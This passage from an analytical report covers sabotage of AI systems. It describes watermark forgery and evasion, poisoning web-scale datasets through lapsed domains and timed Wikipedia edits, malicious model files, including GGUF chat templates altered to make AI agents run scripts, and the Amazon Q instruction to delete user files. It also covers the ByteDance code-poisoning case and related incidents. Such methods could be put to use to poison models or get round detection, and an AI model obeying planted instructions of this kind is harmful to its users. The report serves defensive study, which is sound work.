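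A few forgeries could badly damage people's trust in a watermark. The 48-bit test would wrongly flag about three in ten million genuine photographs. Someone who added the mark to 300 other genuine photographs would increase wrong flags a hundredfold, and the provider could find no fault in the test.

Pang and colleagues propose adding noise to the scores that the public sees. The noise depends on a secret key and on the text, so the same text always gets the same score and an attacker cannot average the noise away by repeating a query. For one watermark, this cut the success rate of score-guided forgery to zero and lowered the tool's accuracy from 98.2% to 97.2%. The noise does not protect against small edits to genuine output. For those, the researchers suggest combining the watermark with a digital signature. A valid signature would show that the text is intact, but anyone could invalidate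 it by changing a single word.

### What SynthID-Image keeps secret

Google's watermark for pictures is the best-documented system in large-scale use. Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025) report in *SynthID-Image* that it had marked more than ten billion images and video frames. The system adds the mark after generation, which is the easiest design to disable in open-source software. Google chose this design partly because one tool can serve all its current and future generators, and because the tool is easy to update or turn off. The tool runs on Google's servers, so customers cannot turn it off themselves.

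In the threat model, attackers may try to remove a watermark, forge one, change the information it carries, or steal the tools and keys to make the other attacks easier. Their options depend on whether they have the tools' weights or can only send queries, how many queries they can make, and whether they can get the same picture with and without the watermark. Such pairs are especially useful because subtracting one picture from the other reveals the watermark.

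Gowal and colleagues compare three ways to offer a watermark:

| Setting | Who can add marks | Who can query the detection tool | Main consequence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Internal | The company | The company, and possibly partners or the public | The company controls keys and pairs |
| Service | Client companies | Clients, and possibly their users | Clients can make pairs |
| Open | Anyone, if the embedding tool is public | Anyone, if the detection tool is public | Removal becomes easy, and forgery becomes the main concern |

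In 2025 Google gave trusted testers access to its detection service. The company keeps the weights and keys private and can limit how often anyone queries the tool. The researchers consider it too difficult to withstand an attacker who has the weights, so they aim only to make attacks through queries too expensive to carry out on a large scale.

The mark has other protections. The embedding tool adapts it to each picture, which makes copying it onto another picture less likely to work. The same prompt and random seed should always give exactly the same marked picture, because otherwise an attacker could generate the picture repeatedly and compare the marks. Google can also leave out pictures that are hard to mark well, such as almost uniform ones, but a saboteur could quietly extend this sensible rule to other pictures.

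To counter forgery, Gowal and colleagues suggest storing a fingerprint of every generated picture, a short list of numbers describing its content. The service would accept a mark only if the picture resembles one in the database. A genuine photograph with a forged mark would fail this check because Google never generated it. But storing billions of fingerprints is expensive, and accidental matches become more common as the database grows. Google would eventually have to delete old fingerprints and could then no longer confirm the marks on those pictures.

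SynthID-Image also avoids the assumption that unmarked pictures produce fair coin tosses. Its detection tool compares a picture's score with the scores of *n* pictures known to be unmarked, and calculates

p = (1 + number of those pictures that score at least as high) / (*n* + 1)

If the tool flags only pictures with p at most 0.1%, its false positive rate will be at most 0.1%, provided the comparison pictures are representative. The developers can update the comparison set without retraining anything, but this also makes the watermark vulnerable to data poisoning. Suppose someone replaces 20 of 10,000 comparison pictures with marked ones. When the tool then tests a marked picture, about ten comparison pictures will score at least as high. The tool flags a picture only if at most nine do, so it would miss about half of all marked pictures.

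A fault in the embedding tool also lasts longer than one in the detection tool. The company can repair a detection tool and run it again on old pictures, but pictures made with a faulty embedding tool are already in circulation, and no later update can add the missing marks. Gowal and colleagues make a similar point about upgrades, noting that the detection tool has to keep recognizing every version of the mark that the company has used.

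In tests with 30 ordinary edits, such as cropping and added noise, a version of the tool for outside partners detected 99.98% of marked pictures at a false positive rate of 0.1%. The tests did not measure resistance to attackers, and the threat model leaves out developers and suppliers who tamper with the tools. Their sabotage could be harder to discover because outside researchers cannot inspect the weights or the comparison set. People with access to the detection service can generate pictures and check whether it flags them, but they would need a large and varied sample to notice if the embedding tool skipped one picture in 100.

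## Observations of systems in use: exposed datasets, unsafe downloads and accidental bugs

Most of the experiments so far did not test how a real saboteur would have to get the poisoned data or altered code to the victim. Researchers have measured parts of that process on the live web and on public model sites. Accidental bugs in working systems provide another kind of evidence.

### Buying lapsed domains

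The addresses listed in LAION and similar datasets stay the same after publication, but the pictures behind them can change. For example, an attacker can buy a listed domain whose owner has stopped paying for it and replace the pictures. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) calls this split-view poisoning, because the dataset's maker and its later users see different pictures at the same address.

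In 2022, the researchers looked up every domain in ten datasets and checked which expired ones were for sale. The table shows five of the ten datasets.

| Dataset | Released | Pictures listed | On lapsed domains | Available for $1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2.3 billion | 0.29% | at least 0.01% |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 million | 1.51% | at least 0.10% |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 million | 0.71% | at least 0.05% |
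| Conceptual Captions 3M | 2018 | 3.3 million | 1.04% | at least 0.08% |
| PubFig | 2010 | 60,000 | 6.48% | at least 0.32% |

Older datasets tend to be more exposed, but new ones are not safe. COYO-700M had lapsed domains on the day of its release because collecting it took almost a year.

Control of at least 0.01% of a dataset often cost no more than $60 a year. In LAION-400M, that share is about 41,000 pictures, at roughly 0.15 cents each. The buyer cannot change their captions, which are part of the published list. If about 0.1% of the pictures relate to dogs, as in the collection that Shan and colleagues examined, 41,000 pictures bought for their price alone would include only about 41 of dogs. Nightshade's results, extrapolated to a very large model, suggested that spoiling one common concept might take nearly 20,000 pictures.

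An attacker can instead choose domains by caption. Carlini and colleagues tried this on their own copy of LAION-400M, using pictures with suitable captions on domains that would have cost $1,000 in total. They replaced 1,000 pictures, or 0.00025% of the dataset, and trained a model that matches pictures with text. In 60% of trials, the model misidentified a picture chosen in advance. In a second test, more than 90% of the attacks made Stable Diffusion's safety filter treat a chosen picture as unsafe. They did not train an image generator in either test.

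Machine-written captions may help a domain's buyer. If a developer downloads the pictures and then has a model caption them, the captions will describe whatever the buyer is serving. The buyer then influences both the picture and its caption, as the dog breeder did.

The attack works only on people who download a dataset after the domain has changed owners. To find out whether people were still downloading the datasets, the researchers bought six lapsed domains from each one and logged the requests. They counted a visitor as downloading a dataset only if it requested at least 90% of that dataset's pictures on their domains, and if at least half of its requests to those domains were for that dataset. They recorded more than 800 such downloads in six months. Their server answered every request with an error message, so nobody received poisoned pictures.

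They also looked for signs that someone had already done this, by searching for domains that had both changed owners and begun to serve different pictures. In Conceptual Captions 3M they found one, which belonged to a domain reseller and served advertisements. They found none in LAION-400M, but the search there was less thorough. They inspected only a few thousand of the more than four million domains with at least one changed picture, and they compared numerical summaries of the pictures instead of the files themselves, so they could have missed an alteration as slight as Nightshade's.

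### Editing Wikipedia just before a snapshot

Language models learn from Wikipedia too, usually from one of the complete copies the site publishes twice a month. Volunteers undo about half of vandalism within five minutes, so a bad edit made at a random moment is unlikely to be in the copy. But the copying software works through the articles in a fixed order, and Carlini and colleagues could predict an article's turn to within about half an hour. Someone who edits an article shortly before its turn can get the edit into the permanent copy even if a volunteer soon removes it from the live site.

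The researchers estimated the chance of success from 18 months of edit records, without changing anything on Wikipedia. A malicious edit fails if it is made after the page is copied, or so early that a volunteer undoes it before then. About 32% of the corrections took more than an hour. Allowing generously for errors in the predicted copying times, they estimated that 6.5% of malicious edits would end up in the English copy. For the other languages they studied, the estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%.

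If 6.5% of malicious edits end up in a copy of Wikipedia, an attacker would need to make about 3,850 edits to get 250 poisoned articles into it. In experiments by Souly and colleagues, 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor that makes a model output gibberish. Wikipedia limits how fast people can edit and blocks vandals, so an attempt this large would probably fail. The estimate also assumes that volunteers would undo poisoned edits no faster than ordinary vandalism, but hundreds of random tokens in an article are easy to spot. Volunteers would probably take longer to remove a false but plausible sentence.

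### What dataset maintainers have changed

The researchers told the maintainers of all ten datasets and proposed a defence based on hashes. The maintainer computes a cryptographic hash of each picture and publishes it with the picture's address. The user's download software then computes the hash of the downloaded picture and discards the picture if the two hashes differ. Conceptual Captions 3M, Conceptual 12M, LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B now come with such hashes. The team also added an optional hash check to img2dataset, the program that made about three-quarters of the requests they had logged.

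The main drawback of requiring hashes to match is that pictures also change for innocent reasons. Of the 3.3 million pictures in the 2018 version of Conceptual Captions 3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million still matched their original hashes. Websites had resized, cropped or re-encoded the other 1.8 million. A developer who insisted on a match would lose 62% of the surviving pictures. COYO-700M uses a kind of hash that ignores small changes, but an attacker can design a poisoned picture to have the same hash as the original.

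Hashes also protect only people who check them. Two older face datasets, PubFig and FaceScrub, had hashes, but of the six most popular download scripts for each, only one could check them. Adoption has also been uneven among newer datasets, and three large ones released after the paper's first version, including Falcon RefinedWeb, came without hashes. Hosting the pictures centrally would solve the problem, but Carlini and colleagues consider this unrealistic for most maintainers because of storage costs, privacy and copyright.

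They proposed copying Wikipedia's articles in random order over a full day. Volunteers took 2.5 hours on average to find vandalism, so this would protect about 1 − 2.5/24, or 90%, of the articles against a randomly timed edit. Another option is to hold each copy back for a day and apply the corrections that trusted editors make in the meantime, which would raise the share of vandalism removed from 50% to 90%. Wikimedia researchers acknowledged the weakness when the team contacted them.

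### Model files that can run code

Downloading a trained model carries a different risk. Many model files use pickle, a format built into Python. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the model, which a computer carries out when it loads the file. An attacker can add instructions that steal passwords or give the attacker control of the computer. SafeTensors, the main alternative, stores only numbers.

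Pickle is still common. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) surveyed the repositories on Hugging Face with at least 1,000 downloads a month. In March 2025, 44.9% of them contained pickle files, and people downloaded the pickle-only repositories more than 400 million times a month. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) looked only at popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, and found pickle in 929 of 10,023 (9.3%). The lower figure suggests that new projects mostly choose other formats. It does not show that pickle use fell by four-fifths in a year, because the later survey left out all the older repositories.

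*A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* (Casey, Santos and Mirakhorli, 2024) gave an earlier, higher figure, classing 59% of the model files in 4,023 leading repositories as unsafe. The figure is higher partly because the study counted NumPy and ONNX as unsafe formats, while *Models Are Codes* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2024) classes them as secure.

Counts of malicious files vary even more. Zhao and colleagues ran their scanner for three months on a financial company's copy of Hugging Face and reported only code that did something hostile, such as stealing browser passwords. *4M Models Scanned* (2025), from the security firm Protect AI, counts any file that can run code as a risk, whatever the code is for. The software company JFrog has also published a count, according to eSecurity Planet's *AI Software Supply Chain Threats Escalate in 2026* (2026). The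 newest scan, in Düzgün's *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (2026), covers every public model repository on Hugging Face.

| Scan | Covered | Found |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Zhao and colleagues, 2024 | 705,000 models and 176,000 datasets | 91 malicious models and 9 malicious dataset scripts |
| Casey and colleagues, 2024 | 12,973 model files | 14 malicious files |
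| Protect AI, to April 2025 | 4.47 million model versions | 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 models |
| JFrog, 2026 | Public model sites | 495 malicious models |
| Düzgün, November 2026 | 3.27 million repositories | 5 malicious models, with 2,428 downloads |

The scans that counted hostile code found very little. The 91 models amount to about one in 7,700, and some hostile files do almost no harm. Of the 14 that Casey and colleagues found, nine opened a connection that gave an outsider control of the computer. Three opened a web browser and displayed a message, one listed the files in a folder, and one printed a boast. The makers of those five seem to have been testing whether the method worked.

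The five models from November 2026 used GGUF, a format popular for running language models on personal computers. Zhao and colleagues had rated it as secure because loading a GGUF file does not run code. In the main campaign, the attacker hid a Windows trojan at the end of the file. The attacker later altered the file's chat template, the text that wraps every prompt, so that the model would show users a command that unpacked the trojan. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) explains that three of the five files instead tried to make AI agents download and run a script. Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by 29 November, but that day KIberblick still found an identical copy of one file on Ollama, another model-sharing site, where its page showed 173 downloads.

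Automatic warnings do not reliably show which files are dangerous. Hugging Face's scanner had labelled 21 of the recent pickle files "unsafe" and 2,998 "caution". Qin and colleagues inspected the 21 by hand and found all of them harmless. In their tests, the open-source scanner that the site uses also flagged 177 of 706 harmless models, and people who see that many false alarms may start to ignore them.

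PyTorch, the most widely used software for building models, now loads pickle files in a restricted mode by default, which blocks unfamiliar instructions. But Kellas and colleagues found that 15.4% of a sample of pickle-only repositories contained a model that would not load this way. Some library developers have disabled this protection so that their users' models keep working.

All these scans look mainly for malware, so a low count is almost no guide to how many models have poisoned weights. Protect AI has also added a check for backdoors in a network's architecture, like the hidden path that Bober-Irizar and colleagues built, but it gives no separate count of these. The nine dataset scripts may matter for poisoning despite their small number, because they run on machines that handle training data.

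### A watermark that people could see

In the summer of 2023, people using the image generator SDXL began to find small coloured dots in their pictures. The details below are user reports from Hugging Face's discussion pages, not controlled measurements.

That July, a user named yekta posted screenshots in *Visible red dots all over the image* and wrote that the dots were clearly visible at normal viewing distance. The example pictures in Hugging Face's documentation had them too. Yekta first took the dots for a bug, since an invisible watermark should not look like that. Another user, who started the thread *StableDiffusionXLPipeline's watermark introduces undesirable pixel noises in generated images*, generated a picture of a burger and fries with and without the watermark, using the same prompt and random seed, and reported that only the marked picture had the specks.

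Diffusers, Hugging Face's software for running image generators, added the watermark in a separate final step. Users told one another how to delete the step or replace it with one that returned the picture unchanged, and several said this had fixed the problem. A user later reported the dots with a faster version of SDXL that ran on the same software, in *pink or green/orange dots in generated images*. This user also replaced the step, and was pleased to be rid of any hidden tracking too. Someone with a newer version of Diffusers saw no dots and wondered whether the developers had fixed the fault, but nobody in the thread confirmed it.

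People removed this watermark without anyone having attacked it. A saboteur could get the same result by making a watermark slightly ugly and letting annoyed users share a way to remove it. The users would have an honest reason for removing it, and the saboteur's change would look like poor workmanship.

The burger thread revealed a less obvious fault. One participant generated five pictures on a local computer and read their watermarks with the matching detection tool. In almost all of them, 48 of 48 bits were correct. The participant then requested five pictures from Hugging Face's hosted service, and almost all of those matched on only about 21 bits. Under the 48-bit test described earlier, an unmarked picture would match on about 24, so the tool was finding no watermark in the hosted pictures.

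The hosted service may have left the mark out, or it may have added the mark and then lost it by compressing the pictures before sending them. In the participant's other tests, saving a picture as a JPEG had lowered the match from 85% to 56% of bits, or about 27 of 48. Some of the ten local pictures in an earlier run had also matched on only 27 bits without any editing, and nobody explained why. Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025), in *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*, later tried SDXL through the interface on its Hugging Face page and also found no mark, which fits both explanations.

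Many users complained about the visible fault, but the missing watermark was noticed only because one person ran the detection tool on a few pictures.

### Lower quality at Anthropic

Companies with large engineering teams also miss faults. In *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), Anthropic described three bugs that made its Claude models give worse answers in August and early September 2025. The bugs were in the systems that run the models, not in the models' weights.

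| Cause | Effect | When |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Software sent some requests to servers set up for much longer texts | Worse answers from Claude Sonnet 4, for 0.8% of requests at first and 16% in the worst hour | From 5 August; Anthropic began the repair on 4 September |
| Engineers misconfigured some servers | Stray Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, and errors in code | 25 August to 2 September |
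| A change in how the model picks the next token exposed a hidden compiler bug | The model sometimes lost its most probable next token | From 25 August; Anthropic reversed the change for Claude Haiku 3.5 on 4 September |

Users noticed the decline in Claude's answers before Anthropic's own tests detected it. Their first reports looked like the usual complaints, and the three bugs caused different symptoms on different platforms, so the reports seemed to contradict one another. Anthropic's standard evaluations missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also limited how far engineers could examine the conversations with bad answers.

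The compiler bug was accidental but resembles the attacks by Clifford, Chen and their colleagues. Parts of the program calculated with different numbers of digits, so they could give different results for which token was most likely. The bug appeared and disappeared with unrelated changes, such as an engineer switching on debugging tools. An inspector looking for a deliberate fault of this kind would face the same difficulty and, if the fault appeared only with a trigger, would not have thousands of user complaints to help.

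### A wrong average in training software

Errors in training software can last much longer. When a batch of examples is too large for a computer's memory, developers split it into parts and add up the gradients before they adjust the weights. This method, called gradient accumulation, should give the same result as processing the whole batch at once, but in several popular libraries it did not.

The mistake was in an average. Suppose one part of a batch has 10 tokens with an average loss of 3, and another has 90 tokens with an average loss of 1. The correct loss for the batch is the total divided by the number of tokens:

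(10 · 3 + 90 · 1) / 100 = 1.2

The software instead averaged the two averages, which gives (3 + 1) / 2 = 2. Each token in the short part therefore had nine times as much influence on the model as each token in the long part. When all the parts contain the same number of tokens, the two methods give the same result, so a test with examples of equal length would not reveal the error.

A user pointed out the problem in 2021, but it remained in widely used code until October 2024. That month, the researcher Benjamin Marie noticed that training runs that should have matched had different losses. Daniel Han of Unsloth, a company that makes fine-tuning software, found the cause and published a fix, and Hugging Face repaired its library soon after.

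The faulty loss was a single number of the right shape, so it would have passed the kind of test that Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov found in popular libraries. The bug lasted three years even though anyone could read the code. A planted bug could well last as long, although this one survived partly because it did only modest harm. Only bugs that somebody eventually found are on record, so the known cases are weak evidence of how long undiscovered bugs last.

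### A camera that signed the wrong pictures

A label can also fail by supporting a false claim. Some cameras use a standard called C2PA to attach a signed record to each photograph, so that others can check where the picture came from and whether anyone has changed it. Unlike an AI watermark, this record supports a claim that the picture is genuine.

Nikon added this feature to its Z6III camera with a software update in late August 2025. Within about two weeks, the photographer Adam Horshack found a way around it while experimenting with the camera's multiple-exposure mode, which overlays one picture on another. The camera would combine an existing unsigned picture with a new exposure and sign the result as its own photograph. Horshack used this to get a valid signature on an AI-made image.

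Nikon suspended the service in September and then revoked all the certificates it had issued. The cryptography had worked correctly, but the camera's software had failed to check what it was signing. A sabotaged embedding tool might similarly mark the wrong pictures with a valid key. Revocation stopped people from relying on false signatures, but it also removed proof of authenticity from genuine photographs taken while the service was running. A saboteur might seek that result to discredit such a scheme.

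### How many generators mark their pictures

A missing watermark is suspicious only if the generator normally adds one. Rijsbosch and colleagues tested 50 widely used image generators, including websites, phone apps and models hosted on Hugging Face. They made at least two pictures with each, read the documentation and any public code, and ran the available detection tools. They found some machine-readable mark in 19 of the 50 (38%). Marks were most common in generators from companies that had built their own models, at eight out of ten.

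The study calls these 19 generators adequate, which is generous. Twelve used metadata, a note stored in the file alongside the picture, which social networks often remove on upload. Eight used an invisible watermark (Google's Gemini used both), but five of those eight put it in only some of their pictures. Only three of the 50 generators had an invisible watermark in every picture tested.

Partial marking may reflect the choice of model rather than a fault. Many apps let users choose among several models, and the researchers tried more than one where they could. Six of the eight watermarks came from the open-source library that popular open models use, and the apps' makers had not mentioned them. Some makers may not have known that their pictures carried a mark, in which case they would be unlikely to notice if it disappeared. The survey could also have missed secret watermarks that have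 no public detection tool.

Under Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, providers of generative AI systems, including open-source ones, must mark their output so that machines can detect it as artificial. The marking method must be effective and robust "as far as this is technically feasible", and providers may use watermarks, metadata, fingerprints or other techniques. Providers that break this rule can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide annual turnover.

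When Rijsbosch and colleagues wrote, the duty was due to apply from August 2026. The EU amended the Act in July 2026, so that date may no longer apply to a particular provider. The duty falls on whoever offers the finished app or website, not on the developer of the model inside it. A small company that relies on someone else's watermarking code would therefore be responsible if the mark stopped working. For interfaces hosted on Hugging Face, where the model's owner and the site share control, it is unclear which of them would be responsible.

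## Reported cases of deliberate sabotage

The most detailed public accusation that someone sabotaged a generator concerns ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok. In August 2024, ByteDance dismissed an intern, Tian Keyu, for tampering with code to disrupt a model's training. Tian admits stopping another intern's programs, but former colleagues accuse him of secretly damaging two models for months, one that generates pictures and one that generates video.

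### ByteDance's account and the lawsuit

The case became public in October 2024 through rumours on the social network WeChat that an intern had corrupted training on more than 8,000 graphics processors and cost a company tens of millions of dollars. ByteDance confirmed that an intern had interfered with a research project but called those figures "seriously exaggerated" (Mo and Goh, 2024). In the statement quoted by Futurism, the company said that its commercial projects and large models were unaffected, but it gave no figure for the loss. *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who ‘maliciously interfered’* (Rogelberg, 2024) presented $10 million in damages as fact in its headline, although the article also reported ByteDance's denial.

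According to Wang and Jin, in *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering, seeks US$1.1m*, ByteDance said in an internal notice on 5 November that Tian had tampered with code in June and July 2024 because he was unhappy with how the team shared its resources. ByteDance sued him in Beijing for 8 million yuan ($1.1 million), another 20,000 yuan in expenses and a public apology. Legal experts cited by TechNode thought the sum was in line with direct losses such as wasted computing power.

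The court ordered Tian to pay 500,000 yuan for breach of contract and to forfeit his wages, according to iFeng's *被字节辞退实习生AI创业融资近3000万美元，叫板“AI教母”？* (2026), which relays a report by Bloomberg, whose journalists saw the ruling. The court rejected ByteDance's claim for 8 million yuan and its demand for an apology. Tian says the 500,000 yuan equals his three years of wages plus some of ByteDance's legal costs. If so, the award does not measure the damage he did. ByteDance appealed, and the appeal was still pending in October 2026.

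### Ten days or nearly five months

Tian gave his own account on a podcast on 12 October 2026, days after news that investors had put almost $30 million into his new company. He said another intern had been taking colleagues' computing power and stopping their programs, and that the team's leader had done nothing about it. Tian therefore had GPT write a program that made the other intern's jobs stop or hang. He said he used it about five times in ten days, did not interfere with anyone else's experiments and never lacked computing power himself. He accepts that this was wrong but denies "poisoning" anything.

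The same day, former colleagues published a statement with code excerpts. TMTPost's *田柯宇“投毒”疑云* compares it with the podcast point by point. The statement dates the first sabotage to March 2024, three months earlier than ByteDance's notice does. The first target was LlamaGen, a small image generator that another intern was training on fewer than 100 processors. LlamaGen relied on a ready-made text encoder, a model that turns captions into numbers. The colleagues say that Tian mixed random noise into the encoder's weights and then rescaled them to keep their overall size the same. Checking their size would not have revealed the change, but the generator could no longer connect captions with pictures.

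According to Huxiu's *双面田柯宇* (2026), the intern spent weeks adjusting settings and checking the storage system while the generator produced blotches of colour. Training recovered when he downloaded a fresh copy of the encoder, but nobody worked out what had been wrong with the old one.

The colleagues say that from May the main target was Goku, a video generator that a large team worked on. The table lists some of the changes they describe.

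| Part of the training software | Alleged change | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weight updates | Some updates increased the loss instead of reducing it | Copies of the model on different machines drifted apart |
| Limit on gradients | The real gradients were larger than the logs showed | Training became unstable while the logs looked normal |
| Order of the examples | The shuffle depended on the clock instead of a fixed number | Machines repeated some examples and missed others, and nobody could replay a failed run |
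| Synchronisation | A machine very occasionally skipped a step that all of them had to complete together | The whole run froze |

Huxiu puts the chance of a skipped step at between one in 262,000 and one in 2.1 million. Large training runs synchronise constantly, so even a fault this rare can stop them often. If 100 machines run the altered code, each synchronises once a second, and the chance is one in a million, the run will freeze about every three hours. An engineer who tests one of those machines alone will wait 12 days on average to see the fault. Huxiu describes the same pattern at ByteDance, where machines that failed in the group worked normally when engineers tested them alone.

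The colleagues say Goku's training broke down every day or two at first, and later could not run steadily for even two or three hours. Staff in Beijing, Shanghai and Seattle took turns watching it around the clock. Tian was in the chat group where they discussed the faults, and the colleagues say he used what he read there to adjust his code.

On 30 July an engineer examining a faulty machine found that someone had edited its copy of PyTorch. The login records showed that only Tian and the machine's owners had used it. Tian said he had wanted to study the code. The next day a colleague found scripts in Tian's personal folder, and the team matched them to the previous months' faults.

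### How far the accusations are proven

Tian's admission and the ruling establish that he interfered with another intern's work and broke his contract. In its notice, ByteDance also accuses him of altering code over two months. The other claims depend on the colleagues' statement. In *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026), iFeng checked the online profiles of three signatories and found that two were joint first authors of the Goku paper. This shows that those two were in a position to know what happened, but not that the published code is genuine or that Tian wrote it. Neither Tian nor ByteDance had responded to the new claims when iFeng published the article.

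The two accounts differ on more than the number of days. Stopping someone's program is obvious and frees the processors for others, while altering a shuffle or reversing an update is hard to notice and leaves the processors in use. If Tian made those changes, the motive he gives does not explain them. Huxiu makes a similar argument and adds that LlamaGen was too small to take much computing power from anyone. However, training on hundreds of processors often fails without sabotage, so some of the breakdowns may have had ordinary causes even if the scripts are genuine.

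Accounts also differ on what Tian did when the company confronted him. Xu (2024), in *Ex-Intern Sued by ByteDance for USD1.1 Million...*, cites an insider who said that Tian blamed another intern and reported the accusations to the police as defamation. Tian denies blaming anyone and says he went to the police, with the company's knowledge, to find out who had written the posts about him.

How he gained access is also unclear. Wu, a TechNode reporter, cites a Chinese news report that the intern exploited a vulnerability connected with Hugging Face to put destructive code into shared models. The colleagues also say he hid a login backdoor in saved checkpoints. Both claims are plausible because pickle files can run code when loaded, but neither has been independently confirmed.

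Besides sabotage, the colleagues accuse Tian of presenting PixArt, an open image-generation model, as his own project's work. They say the software added the word "City" to every prompt so that nobody would recognise PixArt's pictures.

If the colleagues are right, this was code poisoning that degraded performance overall. It was much less subtle than the backdoors in the experiments, which left normal performance almost intact. The team saw that training was failing but took months to consider that someone might be causing it.

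In a different case, a Beijing court has since sentenced an engineer surnamed Wang to five years and ten months in prison for damaging a computer information system, according to IT之家's *北京首例“破坏人工智能模型刑事案件”宣判* (2026). Wang also had to pay his employer about 204,000 yuan. The report calls this the city's first criminal case over damage to an AI model. The offence covers many kinds of damage, including deleting files, so the conviction alone does not show that Wang changed what a model learned.

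### A patient contributor

An outsider needs more time to reach a position of trust. The standard example is the attack on XZ Utils, a set of compression tools found on most Linux systems. Someone using the name Jia Tan began contributing to it in 2021, did useful work for more than two years and became one of its maintainers. In February and March 2024, this person released two versions with a backdoor that could let an attacker run commands on other people's servers.

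The backdoor obeyed only commands signed with a secret key, much like the black-box construction of Goldwasser and colleagues. Harmless-looking test files contained the malicious code, and the script that activated it was in the packaged release but not in the public source code.

Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, discovered the backdoor in XZ Utils in March 2024 because logging in to a test machine took half a second longer than usual. By then the backdoor had reached mainly test versions of Linux. No one is known to have used it, and nobody has publicly established the identity of Jia Tan, the maintainer who added it.

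The XZ Utils backdoor shows that somebody was willing to spend years gaining access to one small project, though the project has nothing to do with AI and the backdoor did not alter any model's output. A change that slightly worsened a generator might have gone unnoticed for longer, since it would not have to slow down logins, as the backdoor did.

### Malware in AI packages

The main attacks on AI software have been quicker and have gone after money or passwords.

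| Target | How the attackers got in | What the code did | Known effect on model output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Add-on for ComfyUI, June 2024 | They published the add-on themselves | Stole passwords, payment details and browsing history | None |
| Ultralytics, December 2024 | Through the project's automatic release system | Used victims' computers to mine cryptocurrency | None |
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | With stolen publishing credentials | Stole passwords and access keys | None |

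A malicious add-on for ComfyUI, a popular program for running image generators, connected it to commercial language models as advertised, but also included altered copies of two companies' software libraries that stole the user's data. A group called NullBulge claimed responsibility and said it was defending artists against AI. In 2025 a California man who had posed as that group pleaded guilty to US charges over a fake AI art program and data stolen from Disney. The protest may have been a cover for theft, which is a reason to treat attackers' stated motives with caution.

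Ultralytics makes widely used software for recognising objects in pictures. Some ComfyUI add-ons install it automatically, so the attack also reached people who only wanted to generate images. Users noticed that their processors were unusually busy. The malicious code was in the packages people downloaded but not in the project's public source code, as with part of the XZ backdoor.

Attackers used stolen credentials to publish malicious versions of LiteLLM, which lets programs communicate with many language models. Its developers traced the theft to Trivy, a security scanner that attackers had already compromised. The malicious versions were available for only a few hours, and people discovered them because a bug in the malware crashed a computer. LiteLLM handles both prompts and answers, so the attackers could have changed what users read, but nothing suggests that they tried.

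One attacker did try to change an AI system's behavior. In July 2025 someone used the public source code of Amazon Q, a coding assistant, to insert an instruction to delete the user's files and cloud data. Amazon released the altered version but said that an error had kept the instruction from working and that no customers had lost anything. Like the altered chat templates in the GGUF files from November 2026, this attack changed the text that accompanies a prompt, not the model's weights.

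### Poison Fountain

Some people, including Nightshade's users, sabotage AI openly as a protest. Poison Fountain, launched in January 2026, has the broader aim of damaging language models in general. Its website says that the project wants to "inflict damage" on machine intelligence, which it describes as a threat to the human species. *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026) explains that website owners can hide the project's links in their pages, leading AI companies' crawlers to an almost endless stream of poisoned text. Much of this text is code with logic errors. An anonymous source told The Register, a technology news site, that the project's members work for major US AI companies, but there is no public proof of this.

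Faulty code has no trigger and competes with an enormous amount of working code on the same subjects, so the 250 documents in the experiments by Souly and colleagues don't reliably indicate how much of it an attacker would need. The experiments on medical falsehoods and brand preferences, which found modest effects, are a closer comparison.

Like Nightshade, Poison Fountain has the weakness that anyone can collect samples of its output and train a filter on them. Developers can also run some of the code and discard programs that fail, though this would not remove every program with a subtle error. Landymore leaves open how many sites will join and how easily companies can filter out the poison.

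TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini*, from August 2026, warns of a "huge risk of collateral damage". If the poison worked, it would harm people who rely on coding assistants, and it might do the most harm to small open projects that lack the resources for careful filtering. There is no public evidence so far that Poison Fountain has made any model worse. Evidence would be hard to get, since companies rarely disclose their training data and a model could be slightly weaker for many other reasons.

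### The Pravda network

The Pravda network is a group of about 150 websites that republish pro-Kremlin claims in dozens of languages. It published millions of articles in 2024 but has few human readers, so some researchers suspect it is meant for AI systems. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, asked ten chatbots about 15 false claims from the network. The chatbots repeated the claims in about a third of their 450 answers, and 56 answers linked to the network's articles.

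Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues asked four chatbots a different set of questions and reached a different conclusion, published in the Harvard Kennedy School *Misinformation Review* in August 2025. Only 5% of the answers repeated disinformation, and 8% referred to the network's sites, often with a warning that they were unreliable. The references appeared mainly in answers about narrow claims that reputable outlets had barely covered. The researchers therefore blamed gaps in the available sources, known as data voids, rather than successful manipulation of the models.

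Much of the difference arises because NewsGuard asked only about falsehoods that the network had spread. This is a good way to find out whether chatbots can fail, but it does not give a reliable estimate of how often they do. The two explanations are compatible, since a propagandist could deliberately publish on subjects that nobody else covers.

Neither result shows that the network poisoned any training data. A chatbot with web search reads pages while it prepares an answer, and the links in NewsGuard's results suggest that this often happened. Reading a page this way does not change the model's weights, so blocking the sites from its search results would solve the problem at once, whereas a false claim learned in training would remain. Asking the same questions with web search switched off would help to distinguish the two cases, although a model that still repeated a claim might have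 learned it from other sites.

### What is missing from the record

There appears to be no confirmed public case of someone planting a bug in open-source software to make a public generator's pictures or text worse, sabotaging a watermark tool, or poisoning a detector. The ByteDance case comes closest to the first of these, but it involved an insider and models still in training.

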